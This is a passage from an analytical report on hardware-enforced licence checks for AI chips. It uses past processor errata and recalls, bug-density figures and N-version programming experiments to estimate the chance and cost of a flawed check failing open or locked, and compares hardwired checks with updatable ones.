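Intel's transactional memory feature, TSX, lets several parts of a program work on shared data without locking it first. If two of them conflict, the processor discards the work and the program falls back on an ordinary lock. Cutress (2014), in *Intel Disables TSX Instructions*, reported that a software developer outside Intel had found a design mistake in TSX that could make the processor behave unpredictably. The mistake affected every Intel Haswell processor then on the market. Intel disabled the feature with a microcode update and did not recall the processors. In 2021 Intel again used microcode to disable TSX by default, on processors from its sixth to tenth generations.

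Disabling TSX caused little disruption because programs that used it also had to work without it, using an ordinary lock. Owners lost some speed, and in 2014 they could turn the feature back on if their motherboard offered the setting. A regulator relying on a chip feature would have no such fallback unless it had kept up inspections or some other check that does not depend on the chip.

AMD's quad-core processors of 2007 had a mistake that was harder to avoid. It concerned address translation, which converts the memory address a program uses into a physical location. The processor looks up the location in a table, and each core keeps copies of some table entries in its own cache. AnandTech's *The "TLB Bug" Explained* traces the error:

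1. A core takes an entry from its cache to update it.
2. Before the core has finished, other activity pushes the old version into a cache that all four cores share.
3. The core puts the updated version back in its own cache, so the chip now holds two versions.
4. Another core picks up the old version and changes it, and the two cores then disagree about the same entry.

A bug in AMD's Barcelona processors could hang the computer or silently corrupt data. AMD's workaround was a firmware setting that stopped the processor from looking for table entries in the cache, so it had to read them from slower main memory each time. *AMD finally shipping bug-free Barcelona CPUs?* (Sandhu, 2008) put the performance loss at up to 40 percent under Microsoft's operating systems.

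AMD insisted that desktop users would not encounter the error. It stopped shipping the server version, Opteron, to most computer makers, according to HPCwire's *AMD Winds Down Year on a Sour Note* (2007). An AMD product manager said in *Errata Problem Did Cause Opteron Delay After All* (Patrizio, 2007) that a proper correction needed new silicon, and volume shipments slipped to the second quarter of 2008. The new stepping moves an entry to the shared cache whenever a core changes it, with little loss of speed. AMD had shipped only about 400,000 quad-core chips by the end of 2007, eWeek reported, so most of the expense came from delayed sales. AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2007 attributes the slow start to "design and process tuning".

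A slowdown like AMD's would cost far more in AI chips, because their buyers pay for speed. At its 2025 rate, Nvidia sells about $148 billion worth of chips a year, and a 10 percent slowdown in those chips would waste nearly $15 billion of what buyers spent.

### Faults that needed new parts

In January 2011 Intel announced a design mistake in its 6 Series chipset, a support chip that connects the processor to disk drives and other devices. According to Smith's *Semi-Critical Intel Atom C2000 SoC Flaw Discovered, Hardware Fix Required* (2017), a transistor controlling some of the disk ports received too much voltage and could wear out early. Clarke's *Intel has late metal fix for design error* (2011) reported that the chip had passed functional tests at Intel and at computer makers, and that only a small percentage of the chips would show the fault. Intel found the fault through stress tests,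 according to Channel Insider's *Intel Chip Flaw Disclosed* (2011).

Although computers with the chip had been on sale for only three weeks, Intel expected to spend $700 million on repairs and replacements, compared with its $475 million charge for the Pentium. It also expected to lose $300 million in revenue that quarter but to recover most of it by the end of the year, so adding the two figures would overstate the cost. The fix changed only a late metal layer, and Intel promised new chips within about a month.

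The Atom C2000, an Intel processor for network and storage equipment, went on sale in 2013 with a similar weakness. One of its clock signals, which most devices need to read their start-up code, could stop after some years of use. Smith reports that changing the circuit board can prevent the failure but probably cannot revive a dead device. Because the chip is soldered to the board, a failure means replacing at least the board.

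Cisco took a $125 million charge for a failing clock component, according to CRN's *Cisco CFO Doesn't Anticipate Any Massive Revenue Impact From Faulty Clock Components*. Cisco did not name the supplier, but the symptoms match the C2000's, and Smith treats the two as the same fault. Cisco expected failures to begin after 18 months of operation and rise markedly after three years, so it planned to replace the oldest equipment first.

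More recently, Intel's 13th- and 14th-generation Core desktop processors became unstable because a clock circuit aged too fast at high voltage and temperature. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* lists four causes. Some motherboards exceeded Intel's power limits, and three errors in microcode or start-up firmware let the processor run fast while hot or request too much voltage. Intel corrected its own errors with microcode updates in 2024. If the voltage logic had been hardwired, an update could not have changed it, and the chips already sold would have kept degrading.

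An update cannot reverse wear, so owners of damaged 13th and 14th generation Intel chips needed new ones. Intel refused a general recall but extended the warranty on boxed processors from three years to five, according to HotHardware's *Intel Extends Warranty For 13th/14th Gen CPUs As Stability Issues Linger*.

In these three cases, a mistake in the design or the microcode made chips age too fast, so an identical replacement would only have postponed the next failure.

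Narayanasamy and colleagues mention AMD's 2006 Opteron recall in a discussion of design errors, but AMD (2006) blamed a "test escape", meaning that some chips were faulty and the factory's tests had missed them. These chips could give inconsistent results when heavy arithmetic coincided with high temperatures inside and outside the processor. Network Computing's *AMD Reports Potential Heat Problem With Some Opteron Chips* explains that AMD and a computer maker found the fault while testing for a customer who planned to run a server cluster in extreme conditions. As many as 3,000 suspect chips were at customer sites. AMD supplied a program to identify them, deliberately set to flag some good chips too, and exchanged the suspect chips for free.

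| Case | Type of fault | Extent | Remedy and reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-core Opteron, 2006 | Manufacturing fault that tests missed | Up to 3,000 chips | Free exchange |
| Quad-core Opteron and Phenom, 2007 | Design mistake | About 400,000 shipped by year-end | Slow workaround, new stepping, delayed sales |
| 6 Series chipset, 2011 | Design mistake causing early ageing | Every copy, though few would fail | New stepping and replacement parts, $700 million |
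| TSX, 2014 | Design mistake | Every Haswell chip then on the market | Feature switched off, no recall |
| Atom C2000, 2017 | Probably a design mistake causing early ageing | Every copy, failing over several years | New stepping and replacement boards, $125 million at Cisco |
| 13th- and 14th-generation Core, 2024 | Early ageing, partly from microcode errors | Some desktop chips | Microcode, exchanges and a longer warranty |

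### What makes an exchange expensive

The number of faulty chips is a poor guide to the cost of replacing them, because most owners may never ask for a replacement. Four months after Intel offered to replace flawed Pentiums, owners had returned fewer than 10 percent of them. Eligibility rules further reduce the number of replacements. Cisco promised to replace only equipment that was under warranty or covered by a service contract as of 16 November 2016, according to Computerworld's *HPE joins Cisco, Juniper with faulty clock technology problem*. In the 2024 case, a customer had to notice the crashes, suspect the processor and then contact the right company. Intel dealt directly with buyers of boxed processors and sent everyone else to the maker of their computer.

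The cost of replacing a chip can depend more on how it is attached than on its price. A Pentium owner could pull the processor out of its socket, but the owner of a C2000 device had to replace the whole board, including the parts that still worked. Many AI chips share a board with other expensive processors. They also have memory sealed into the same package, so a manufacturer replacing one has to supply new memory too.

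Downtime was a minor cost for the owner of a home computer, but it could be a major one for the owner of an AI data centre, because racks, cooling and networking also stand idle when the chips stop.

Liability determines who pays these costs. AMD exchanged the Opterons free, but said in its notice that it "assumes no liability whatsoever" beyond its standard terms of sale. Cisco had to budget for a fault in another company's component. If the law required a hardwired licence check, the manufacturer could argue that the government should pay for mistakes in it, because no customer had ordered the feature. A legislature would do better to settle who is liable before the chips go on sale, while the manufacturer still has a reason to test thoroughly.

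### Replacing a year's output of Nvidia chips

The research organisation Epoch AI counts AI chips in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were in operation. The other 4 million reflect an assumed delay of three months between sale and use. If a mistake were found quickly, many of the affected chips would therefore still be waiting to be installed, when they are easiest to exchange.

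These totals are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates its confidence highest for Nvidia, whose figures rest on reported revenue, and lowest for Amazon. Even the Nvidia estimates can have wide ranges. The table in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts sales of the older A100 in early 2022 at 148,000, with a likely range of 113,000 to 191,000.

According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5 percent of the total for the companies it covers. That implies a total of about 4.5 million. If every AI chip sold by then had contained the same faulty block, replacing them all at that rate would have taken more than 13 months.

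A mistake in one company's design is more likely. Suppose a year's worth of Nvidia's accelerators has a faulty licence check, and Nvidia has to replace them all in late 2026. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from computing products at $111.0 billion for February to October 2025, or $148 billion at an annual rate.

Nvidia's revenue and shipments in late 2025 work out to about $15,000 per H100 equivalent. A Blackwell chip counts as roughly two and a half H100s, which puts its price at about $37,000. The true average was probably higher, because sales were growing fast and the revenue figure comes from a slightly earlier quarter than the shipment figure. $148 billion buys 3.7 million chips at $40,000 each.

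The cost of replacing them depends on these assumptions:

- Each new chip costs Nvidia a quarter of its price to make. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.
- Shipping, labour and damaged parts cost $1,000 a chip.
- The factories are full, so every replacement displaces a sale. Four-fifths of the disappointed buyers wait and the rest cancel.

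| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Making 3.7 million replacements | $37 billion |
| Shipping and installation | $4 billion |
| Profit lost on cancelled sales | $22 billion |
| **Total** | **$63 billion** |

New masks would add about a thousandth of the manufacturing cost. The biggest uncertainty is how many buyers would cancel. The total would be $41 billion if they all waited and $152 billion if they all cancelled. Nvidia could probably survive the lower cost, since it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter, but a smaller chip company could not absorb a bill as large relative to its sales.

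Current output gives an estimate of how long replacement would take. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. If computing products made up the same share as in 2025, they brought in about $91 billion. At that rate, replacing $148 billion worth of chips would take 4.9 months of production. It would have taken a full year at the 2025 rate, so fast growth makes it easier to replace an old generation. The estimate assumes that factories can make the corrected chip as readily as the current one. That is optimistic, because Nvidia has begun shipping the next generation, Vera Rubin, which costs more per chip and may not fit the old boards.

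### If the check fails locked

Owners of locked chips would all want replacements, and the manufacturer could easily find these owners, but they would have to wait. The respin would take two to five months, and the exchange would take another five, even with every factory line devoted to it. The average owner would wait between four and a half and seven and a half months.

Over five years of use, $148 billion worth of chips costs its owners $81 million a day. The wait would waste $11 billion to $18 billion, not counting idle buildings and networks. Nvidia might prefer to keep three-quarters of its output for paying customers, in which case the exchange would take about 20 months and the loss would rise to between $29 billion and $36 billion. The regulator could not use anything in the chip to restore service in the meantime, however urgent the need.

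This calculation assumes that all the chips lock at once, which might happen if the authoriser changed the licences and the blocks mishandled the change. A counter that overflows after a fixed period of use, like the one behind AMD's 1,044-day hang, would lock chips roughly in the order customers switched them on. Other customers would have warning from the first failures. Nvidia could then replace chips in order of age, as Cisco planned with its routers, and keep up with the failures by setting aside about two-fifths of its output for a year. It would need to find the cause quickly, because the corrected chips would still be months away.

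### If the check fails open

A chip that no longer needs a licence still works, so its owner can ignore a recall. The manufacturer would have to recover 99.7 percent of the 3.7 million chips to stay below Petrie's limit of 10,000 unauthorised chips.

AI chips have fewer and larger owners than the Pentium had, which makes a recall easier. The biggest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If these companies returned every chip, and other buyers returned a quarter of theirs, as large companies did with the Pentium, about two-thirds of the chips would come back. That would leave 1.2 million chips unreturned, more than 120 times Petrie's limit.

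Law-abiding owners might welcome the exchange. A chip that has served two of its five years has lost two-fifths of its value, so the owner of a $40,000 chip would gain $16,000 by swapping it for a new one. The manufacturer could save money by offering credit for the remaining value instead. But the offer is least attractive to people who want to compute without permission, because they would be giving up chips that let them do so. A recall would therefore bring back mostly the chips that worry a regulator least, and it could raise the black-market price of the rest.

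Some owners could not respond to a recall without incriminating themselves, because their chips were smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports analysts' claim that smugglers have moved up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI chips, and more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth to China. The two figures are at least consistent with each other, at about a kilowatt per chip. If the claim is roughly right, a recall would miss far more than 10,000 chips even if every legitimate buyer complied.

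The regulator has some leverage over companies that keep growing, because it could refuse licences for their new chips until they return the old ones. This would work on a cloud provider that buys every generation, but a group that doesn't need more chips would lose nothing by ignoring the demand. Returned chips would also need to be destroyed under supervision, since a stolen one would be worth more than a chip with a working check.

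The cheapest option is to wait for the faulty chips to go out of use. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. If its chip output doubled every year, the chips sold in one year would make up half of all it had ever sold by the end of that year, a quarter after another year and an eighth after two. But the old chips would not become slower, so a group with enough of them to train a dangerous model in 2026 could still train it in 2030, and would probably need fewer chips by then if training methods had improved.

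## Estimating the risk and cost for a hardwired governance mechanism

A hardwired licence check of about 40,000 transistors, with a completed formal proof, has perhaps a 2 percent chance of going on sale with a design mistake that makes it fail open or locked. The chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 14 percent. For one year's output of Nvidia's AI chips, the 2 percent figure implies an expected cost of about $1.5 billion, or 1 percent of sales. These estimates are rough because the rates come from other circuits and several steps rest on assumptions. They leave out stolen keys, physical attacks and new mathematical attacks on the signature scheme.

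### Scaling down from Intel's errata

The simplest estimate divides a processor's errata by its transistor count. *RemembERR* found 743 distinct errata over 12 generations of Intel's Core processors, or about 62 per generation. A 2012 Core i7 has 1.4 billion transistors, which would mean about one erratum per 23 million transistors. At that rate, a security block of 40,000 transistors would have about a 1 in 560 chance of containing one.

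This estimate is too low, partly because many errata persisted from one generation to the next and the figure of 62 includes each of them only once. Intel's lists had 2,057 entries before duplicates were merged, or 171 per generation. Using 171 instead would raise the chance to 0.5 percent.

Repeated circuitry affects the estimate more, because copying a circuit adds few new mistakes. If nine-tenths of the processor's transistors are copies (an assumption), nearly all the errata are in the remaining tenth. That would multiply the original 0.18 percent by ten.

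A security block would also be new, whereas much of a Core processor is reused from earlier ones. Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* gives an example of how much reuse helps. Intel had to write most of the Pentium Pro's microcode from scratch, and microcode accounted for over 30 percent of the bugs found before tape-out. The Pentium 4 reused many of the same algorithms, and microcode's share of the bugs fell below 14 percent.

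Connections to the rest of the chip add further risk. Engineers found 5,809 bugs by simulating the Pentium 4, 2,398 of them (41 percent) with a model of the full chip rather than in separate tests of its main parts. *When a Patch is Not Enough* reports that security bugs arising from interactions between modules are extremely difficult to detect in practice. People will also search a licence check for mistakes that ordinary customers would never encounter.

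### Why the respin rate is too high

The Siemens survey seems to support the opposite conclusion, since 95 percent of respondents in 2026 did not report first-silicon success. But firmware, power, clocking and timing problems also contributed to respins, so the 95 percent figure is not the rate of logic mistakes. *A Unified Methodology for Pre-Silicon Verification and Post-Silicon Validation* (2011), by Adir, Copty and colleagues, states that close to 50 percent of chips need an unplanned extra tape-out because of functional bugs, but gives no source for the figure.

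Both percentages describe whole chips. Suppose a chip consists of 1,000 different circuits, each equally likely to cause a respin and independent of the others. A 50 percent respin rate then implies a 0.07 percent chance per circuit, and a 95 percent rate implies 0.3 percent. Like the estimate from errata, these figures are weak because they treat a new security circuit as an average one. Respin rates also describe mistakes that engineers found and corrected before sale.

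### A middle estimate from bug densities

A better method is to estimate how many bugs engineers introduce into a circuit and how many remain when it is sold. Intel recorded 7,855 logic bugs in the Pentium 4 before tape-out, in a design with 42 million transistors and just over a million lines of RTL. That is about 7.5 bugs per 1,000 lines, or one per 5,300 transistors. At that rate per line, a security block of roughly 1,000 lines would start with about 7.5 bugs.

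Other figures suggest that this is reasonable, or somewhat low. The University of Texas's *VLSI-1 Class Notes* (2018) give 800 bugs before tape-out for the original Pentium, or about 10 when scaled to a circuit the size of a security block. SemiWiki cites an industry rule of thumb that new code has 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines.

The class notes also give 2,240 bugs before tape-out for the Pentium Pro. When the chip went on sale, Gwennap counted 30 known problems, or 1.3 percent of all the bugs found by then. The Pentium had 21 errata and 800 earlier bugs, which gives 2.6 percent. Both shares would be higher if they included errata discovered later. Applying 1.3 percent to 7.5 bugs gives 0.1, so about one security block in ten would go on sale with a mistake of some kind.

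Many of those mistakes would be harmless. Hicks and colleagues judged 9 percent of AMD errata critical to security, but those errata came from whole processors. A licence check is more like OpenTitan, the open-source security chip. In *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects*, Ah-kiow and Tan (2024) examined 170 OpenTitan design bugs and judged that 90 (53 percent) affected security. Cryptographic circuits had the most security bugs. Ah-kiow and Tan classified the bugs by hand, and most of the 170 would never have reached a customer.

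Of the 90 security bugs, 47 affected integrity (data or behaviour could be wrong) and 43 affected availability (something could stop working), with some affecting both. In a licence check, an integrity bug might let the chip run without a valid licence, and an availability bug might lock the chip. The estimate therefore divides serious mistakes equally between these two outcomes. This probably exaggerates the chance of locking after sale, because early tests expose a chip that refuses valid licences.

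| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the block before verification | 7.5 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Share that survive until sale | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Share that make the check fail open or locked | 9% | 53% | 53% |
| **Chance of at least one serious mistake** | **0.9%** | **5%** | **34%** |

The high case assumes 2,000 lines of RTL with 15 bugs per 1,000 lines. The Pentium 4's average could underestimate the number of lines a security block needs, because a few lines of RTL can describe a large memory.

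### What a formal proof changes

Intel's Core i7 execution cluster is a rough guide to how much a proof helps. Kaivola and colleagues write that a cluster usually has a few hundred thousand lines of RTL, and three bugs in this one reached first silicon, or roughly one per 100,000 lines. The middle estimate for ordinary verification is about ten per 100,000 lines, even though it counts only bugs that survive until sale. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a proof removes nine-tenths of the mistakes engineers make in the circuit.

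A proof is less effective against mistakes in the engineers' understanding of what they had to build. In a study of the Pentium 4's bugs, Intel attributed 11.4 percent to miscommunication, 9.3 percent to problems in the definition of the microarchitecture (the chip's internal organisation), 4.4 percent to documentation and 2.8 percent to features defined late. The estimate assumes that a proof catches none of these bugs, which make up about 28 percent of the total. This is more pessimistic than Intel's experience with the Core i7, but Intel had specified and tested its instruction set over decades, and a licence rule would be new.

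The proof then leaves 28 percent of serious mistakes plus a tenth of the other 72 percent, or 35 percent in all. That lowers the middle estimate from 5 percent to about 2 percent, and the range to 0.3–14 percent.

The underlying bug rates are 17 to 31 years old. AI should lower the rates for new circuits, but it also helps attackers find the mistakes that remain.

### Ten thousand copies and several designs

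If Petrie's 10,000 security blocks all have the same design, the chance of a design mistake is the same as for one block. If there is a 2 percent chance that the design fails open, there is a 2 percent chance that all 10,000 blocks have the mistake and a 98 percent chance that none do.

Using different designs changes the arithmetic. Suppose a chip has k designs, and each controls functions the chip cannot work without. Each design has a probability o of failing open and l of failing locked. If the designs are independent,

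- an owner can bypass the whole check only if every design fails open, which has a probability of o<sup>k</sup>;
- the chip locks if even one design fails locked, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − l)<sup>k</sup>.

If each of three designs has a 2 percent chance of each failure, twice the middle estimate of 1 percent, using all three lowers the chance of a bypass from 2 percent to 0.0008 percent, or 1 in 125,000. This is a great improvement for a regulator, but it also raises the chance that the chip locks and stops working for the customer from 2 to 5.9 percent.

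Guarding each function with three blocks of different designs, and letting it run if any two vote to accept their licences, could reduce both risks. If mistakes were independent, the chance of a bypass and the chance of a locked chip would each be 0.12 percent. Ten thousand groups of three would need 1.2 billion transistors, or 1.5 percent of those in an Nvidia H100. But the circuit that counts the votes would be a new weak point, because an attacker who disturbed it could bypass all three blocks.

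### Whether different designs fail independently

Programmers have done more than chip designers to test whether separate teams make unrelated mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and a vote among their outputs decides each answer. The method works best if the teams' mistakes are unrelated.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on the same million inputs and compared its answers with those of a program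 they had already tested extensively.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, and six of those never failed. The researchers used each program's failure rate to calculate how often at least two would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the expected number as 127 in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

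About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, some programmers testing whether three points lie on a straight line checked for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The specification was clear, and the programmers separately overlooked the same case.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual programming process and too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available, and that the critics had not tested for independence. Their best evidence is a later NASA study of 20 programs,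 which used methods close to those the critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They tried each of 23 models in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

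Writing the programs in different languages helped little. Both programs failed at least once in 146 of the mixed-language pairs, and in 81 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. A chip company that asked several AI systems to write its security blocks could therefore get the same mistake in every design. The tested models are no longer the best available, but better models could still make the same mistakes as one another.

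Diversity reduced failures in both experiments, though by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. In the 1986 experiment, the average program failed on 700 inputs in a million, and groups of three that voted failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one, based on the programs' individual failure rates. In the AI experiment, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

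These experiments count failures on the same input, which is the right measure for a vote on a missile launch. In a licence check, each block receives its own licence, so an owner attacking the check can send each design whatever input defeats it. The owner can then defeat all three designs even if their mistakes are unrelated. The risk therefore depends on how likely one project is to produce several flawed designs.

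Rushby's *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* gives a formula for this kind of dependence. The chance that two systems both fail is the product of their failure probabilities, plus a covariance term that grows if the same situations are difficult for both. The same reasoning applies to licence rules. Suppose one rule in ten is confusing, and a team has an 11 percent chance of getting a confusing rule wrong and a 1 percent chance of getting a clear one wrong. The average is still 2 percent, but the chance that three teams all get the same rule wrong is 0.013 percent, about 17 times what it would be if their errors were independent.

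The shared part could be much larger. If the 28 percent of Pentium 4 bugs that came from definition and communication are typical of mistakes that every team would share, the results change as follows:

| Arrangement | Chance of a bypass | Chance the chip locks |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 2% | 2% |
| Three independent designs, all must accept | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| Three designs with 28% of mistakes shared, all must accept | 0.6% | 4.8% |
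| Three independent designs, any two must accept | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three designs with 28% of mistakes shared, any two must accept | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Shared mistakes make a bypass 700 times as likely as the formula for three independent designs predicts. Confirming the formula's figure by experiment would be impractical, because to be 95 percent confident of a rate below 0.0008 percent, researchers would need to build about 375,000 separate sets of three designs and find none that an owner could bypass. Butler and Finelli make the same point about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failure rates are very low.

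*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) suggests combining an ordinary system with one so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have no faults. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) explains that the chance of both failing is at most the ordinary system's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the simple one has a fault, even if their failures are not independent.

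That failure rate describes ordinary use, so the bound is weaker against an attacker. If the ordinary design has an exploitable mistake, a determined owner may be able to trigger it every time. In the worst case, only the simple design provides protection, and the chance of a bypass is the chance that the simple design has a mistake. A company with a limited budget might therefore do better to simplify one design and prove it correct than to build three complicated ones.

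### The expected cost of a mistake

Each outcome's expected cost is its probability multiplied by its cost. The calculation below covers one year's output of Nvidia chips at the 2025 rate, or 3.7 million chips that sold for $148 billion. It assumes a single design and splits the middle estimate of 2 percent equally between failing open and failing locked. It assumes a 10 percent chance that engineers find a mistake in first silicon that requires a full respin of its own.

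Exchanging all the chips costs $63 billion. If they lock, owners also lose about $15 billion while they wait for replacements.

| Outcome | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake found in first silicon | 10% | $0.8 billion | $0.08 billion |
| Check fails locked after sale | 1% | $78 billion | $0.78 billion |
| Check fails open after sale | 1% | $63 billion | $0.63 billion |
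| **Total** | | | **$1.5 billion** |

This comes to about $400 per chip. The total would be $0.3 billion with the low estimate of the flaw probability and $10 billion with the high estimate. These figures are averages. A company would most likely pay nothing, with a small chance of a bill large enough to bankrupt most chip companies.

Mistakes found after sale account for about 95 percent of the expected cost, although they are much less likely than a respin. A common engineering rule is that a bug costs ten times as much to fix at each later stage. In the University of Texas notes, the cost rises this way from $1 to $1 million, and about 1 percent of the bugs in their example cause nearly a third of the cost. The slide set *Chips with Confidence* (2016) uses a scale from $1,000 during design to $1 billion in a finished product. But Albin, in *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, found no public studies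 that support the tenfold rule for hardware, and traced similar charts to software studies from the 1970s. In the Nvidia example, an exchange costs about 76 times as much as a full respin.

By these figures, a formal proof that lowers the flaw probability from 5 to 2 percent would save about $2.1 billion in expected replacement costs and might cost $225,000. Even if it removed only a hundredth as much risk, it would save about $21 million, many times its cost.

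The case for three designs is less clear. If each failure again has a 2 percent chance and 28 percent of mistakes are shared, requiring all three to accept a licence reduces the chance of a bypass by 1.4 percentage points but raises the chance of locking by 2.8 points. The added locking risk costs $2.2 billion on average. Three designs are worthwhile only if a bypass would cause more than about $150 billion in harm, including the cost of any exchange of the chips.

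### When hardwiring is cheaper than allowing updates

An updatable licence check avoids most replacement costs, but someone could abuse the update system to remove the rule or lock the chips. Ignoring the small cost of issuing a correction, hardwiring is cheaper when

p × C < q × L

Here p is the chance of a serious mistake in the hardwired check, C is the cost of correcting it after sale, q is the chance that someone abuses the update system during the chips' five years of use, and L is the loss if they do.

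In the Nvidia example, C averages about $70 billion. With p at 2 percent, the left side is $1.4 billion. If abuse would cause a $100 billion loss, hardwiring is cheaper when the chance of abuse is above 1.4 percent.

This rule leaves out one cost of hardwiring. If a hardwired check fails open, people can use the chips without permission, and an exchange will probably not reach the owners who matter most. Suppose this causes the same loss L as abuse of the update system. Half of serious mistakes make the check fail open, so hardwiring adds an expected loss of half of p times L. This raises the break-even chance of abuse from 1.4 to 2.4 percent.

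An updatable check can fail open too. If the owners of those chips refused to install the correction, the extra loss would apply to both designs and cancel out. The true break-even point therefore lies somewhere between the two figures. The table gives that range for different losses and flaw probabilities:

| Loss from abuse | Flaw probability 0.3% | Flaw probability 2% | Flaw probability 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
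| $10 billion | 2.1–2.3% | 14–15% | 98% or more |
| $100 billion | 0.2–0.4% | 1.4–2.4% | 10–17% |
| $1 trillion | 0.02–0.2% | 0.1–1.1% | 1–8% |

Hardwiring is cheaper when the chance of abuse is above the range in the table, and allowing updates is cheaper when it is below. As the possible loss grows, the cost of replacing chips matters less. If abuse and a bypass would both be catastrophic, and updates could reach the chips that fail open, the choice depends on whether the hardwired check failing open is less likely than someone abusing the updates.

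Replacement cost has a modest effect on the answer. The earlier estimates for an exchange ranged from $41 billion to $152 billion, depending on how many buyers cancelled. Across that range, the 1.4 percent break-even point moves only between 1.0 and 3.2 percent. The flaw probability has a much larger effect, but engineers can narrow the estimate of it before tape-out with proofs and invited attacks.

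The chance of abuse is likely to decide whether updates should be allowed, but there is little evidence about it. Suppose any three of five governments can approve an update, and each government's key has a 5 percent chance of being stolen over five years. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three keys is about 0.1 percent. If the chance of a flaw is 2 percent and the loss would be $100 billion, allowing updates is clearly cheaper.

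But the five governments might store their keys in the same model of security device, so a single design mistake could expose all five. If the device has a 5 percent chance of containing such a flaw, the chance of abuse rises to about 5 percent, and hardwiring becomes cheaper.
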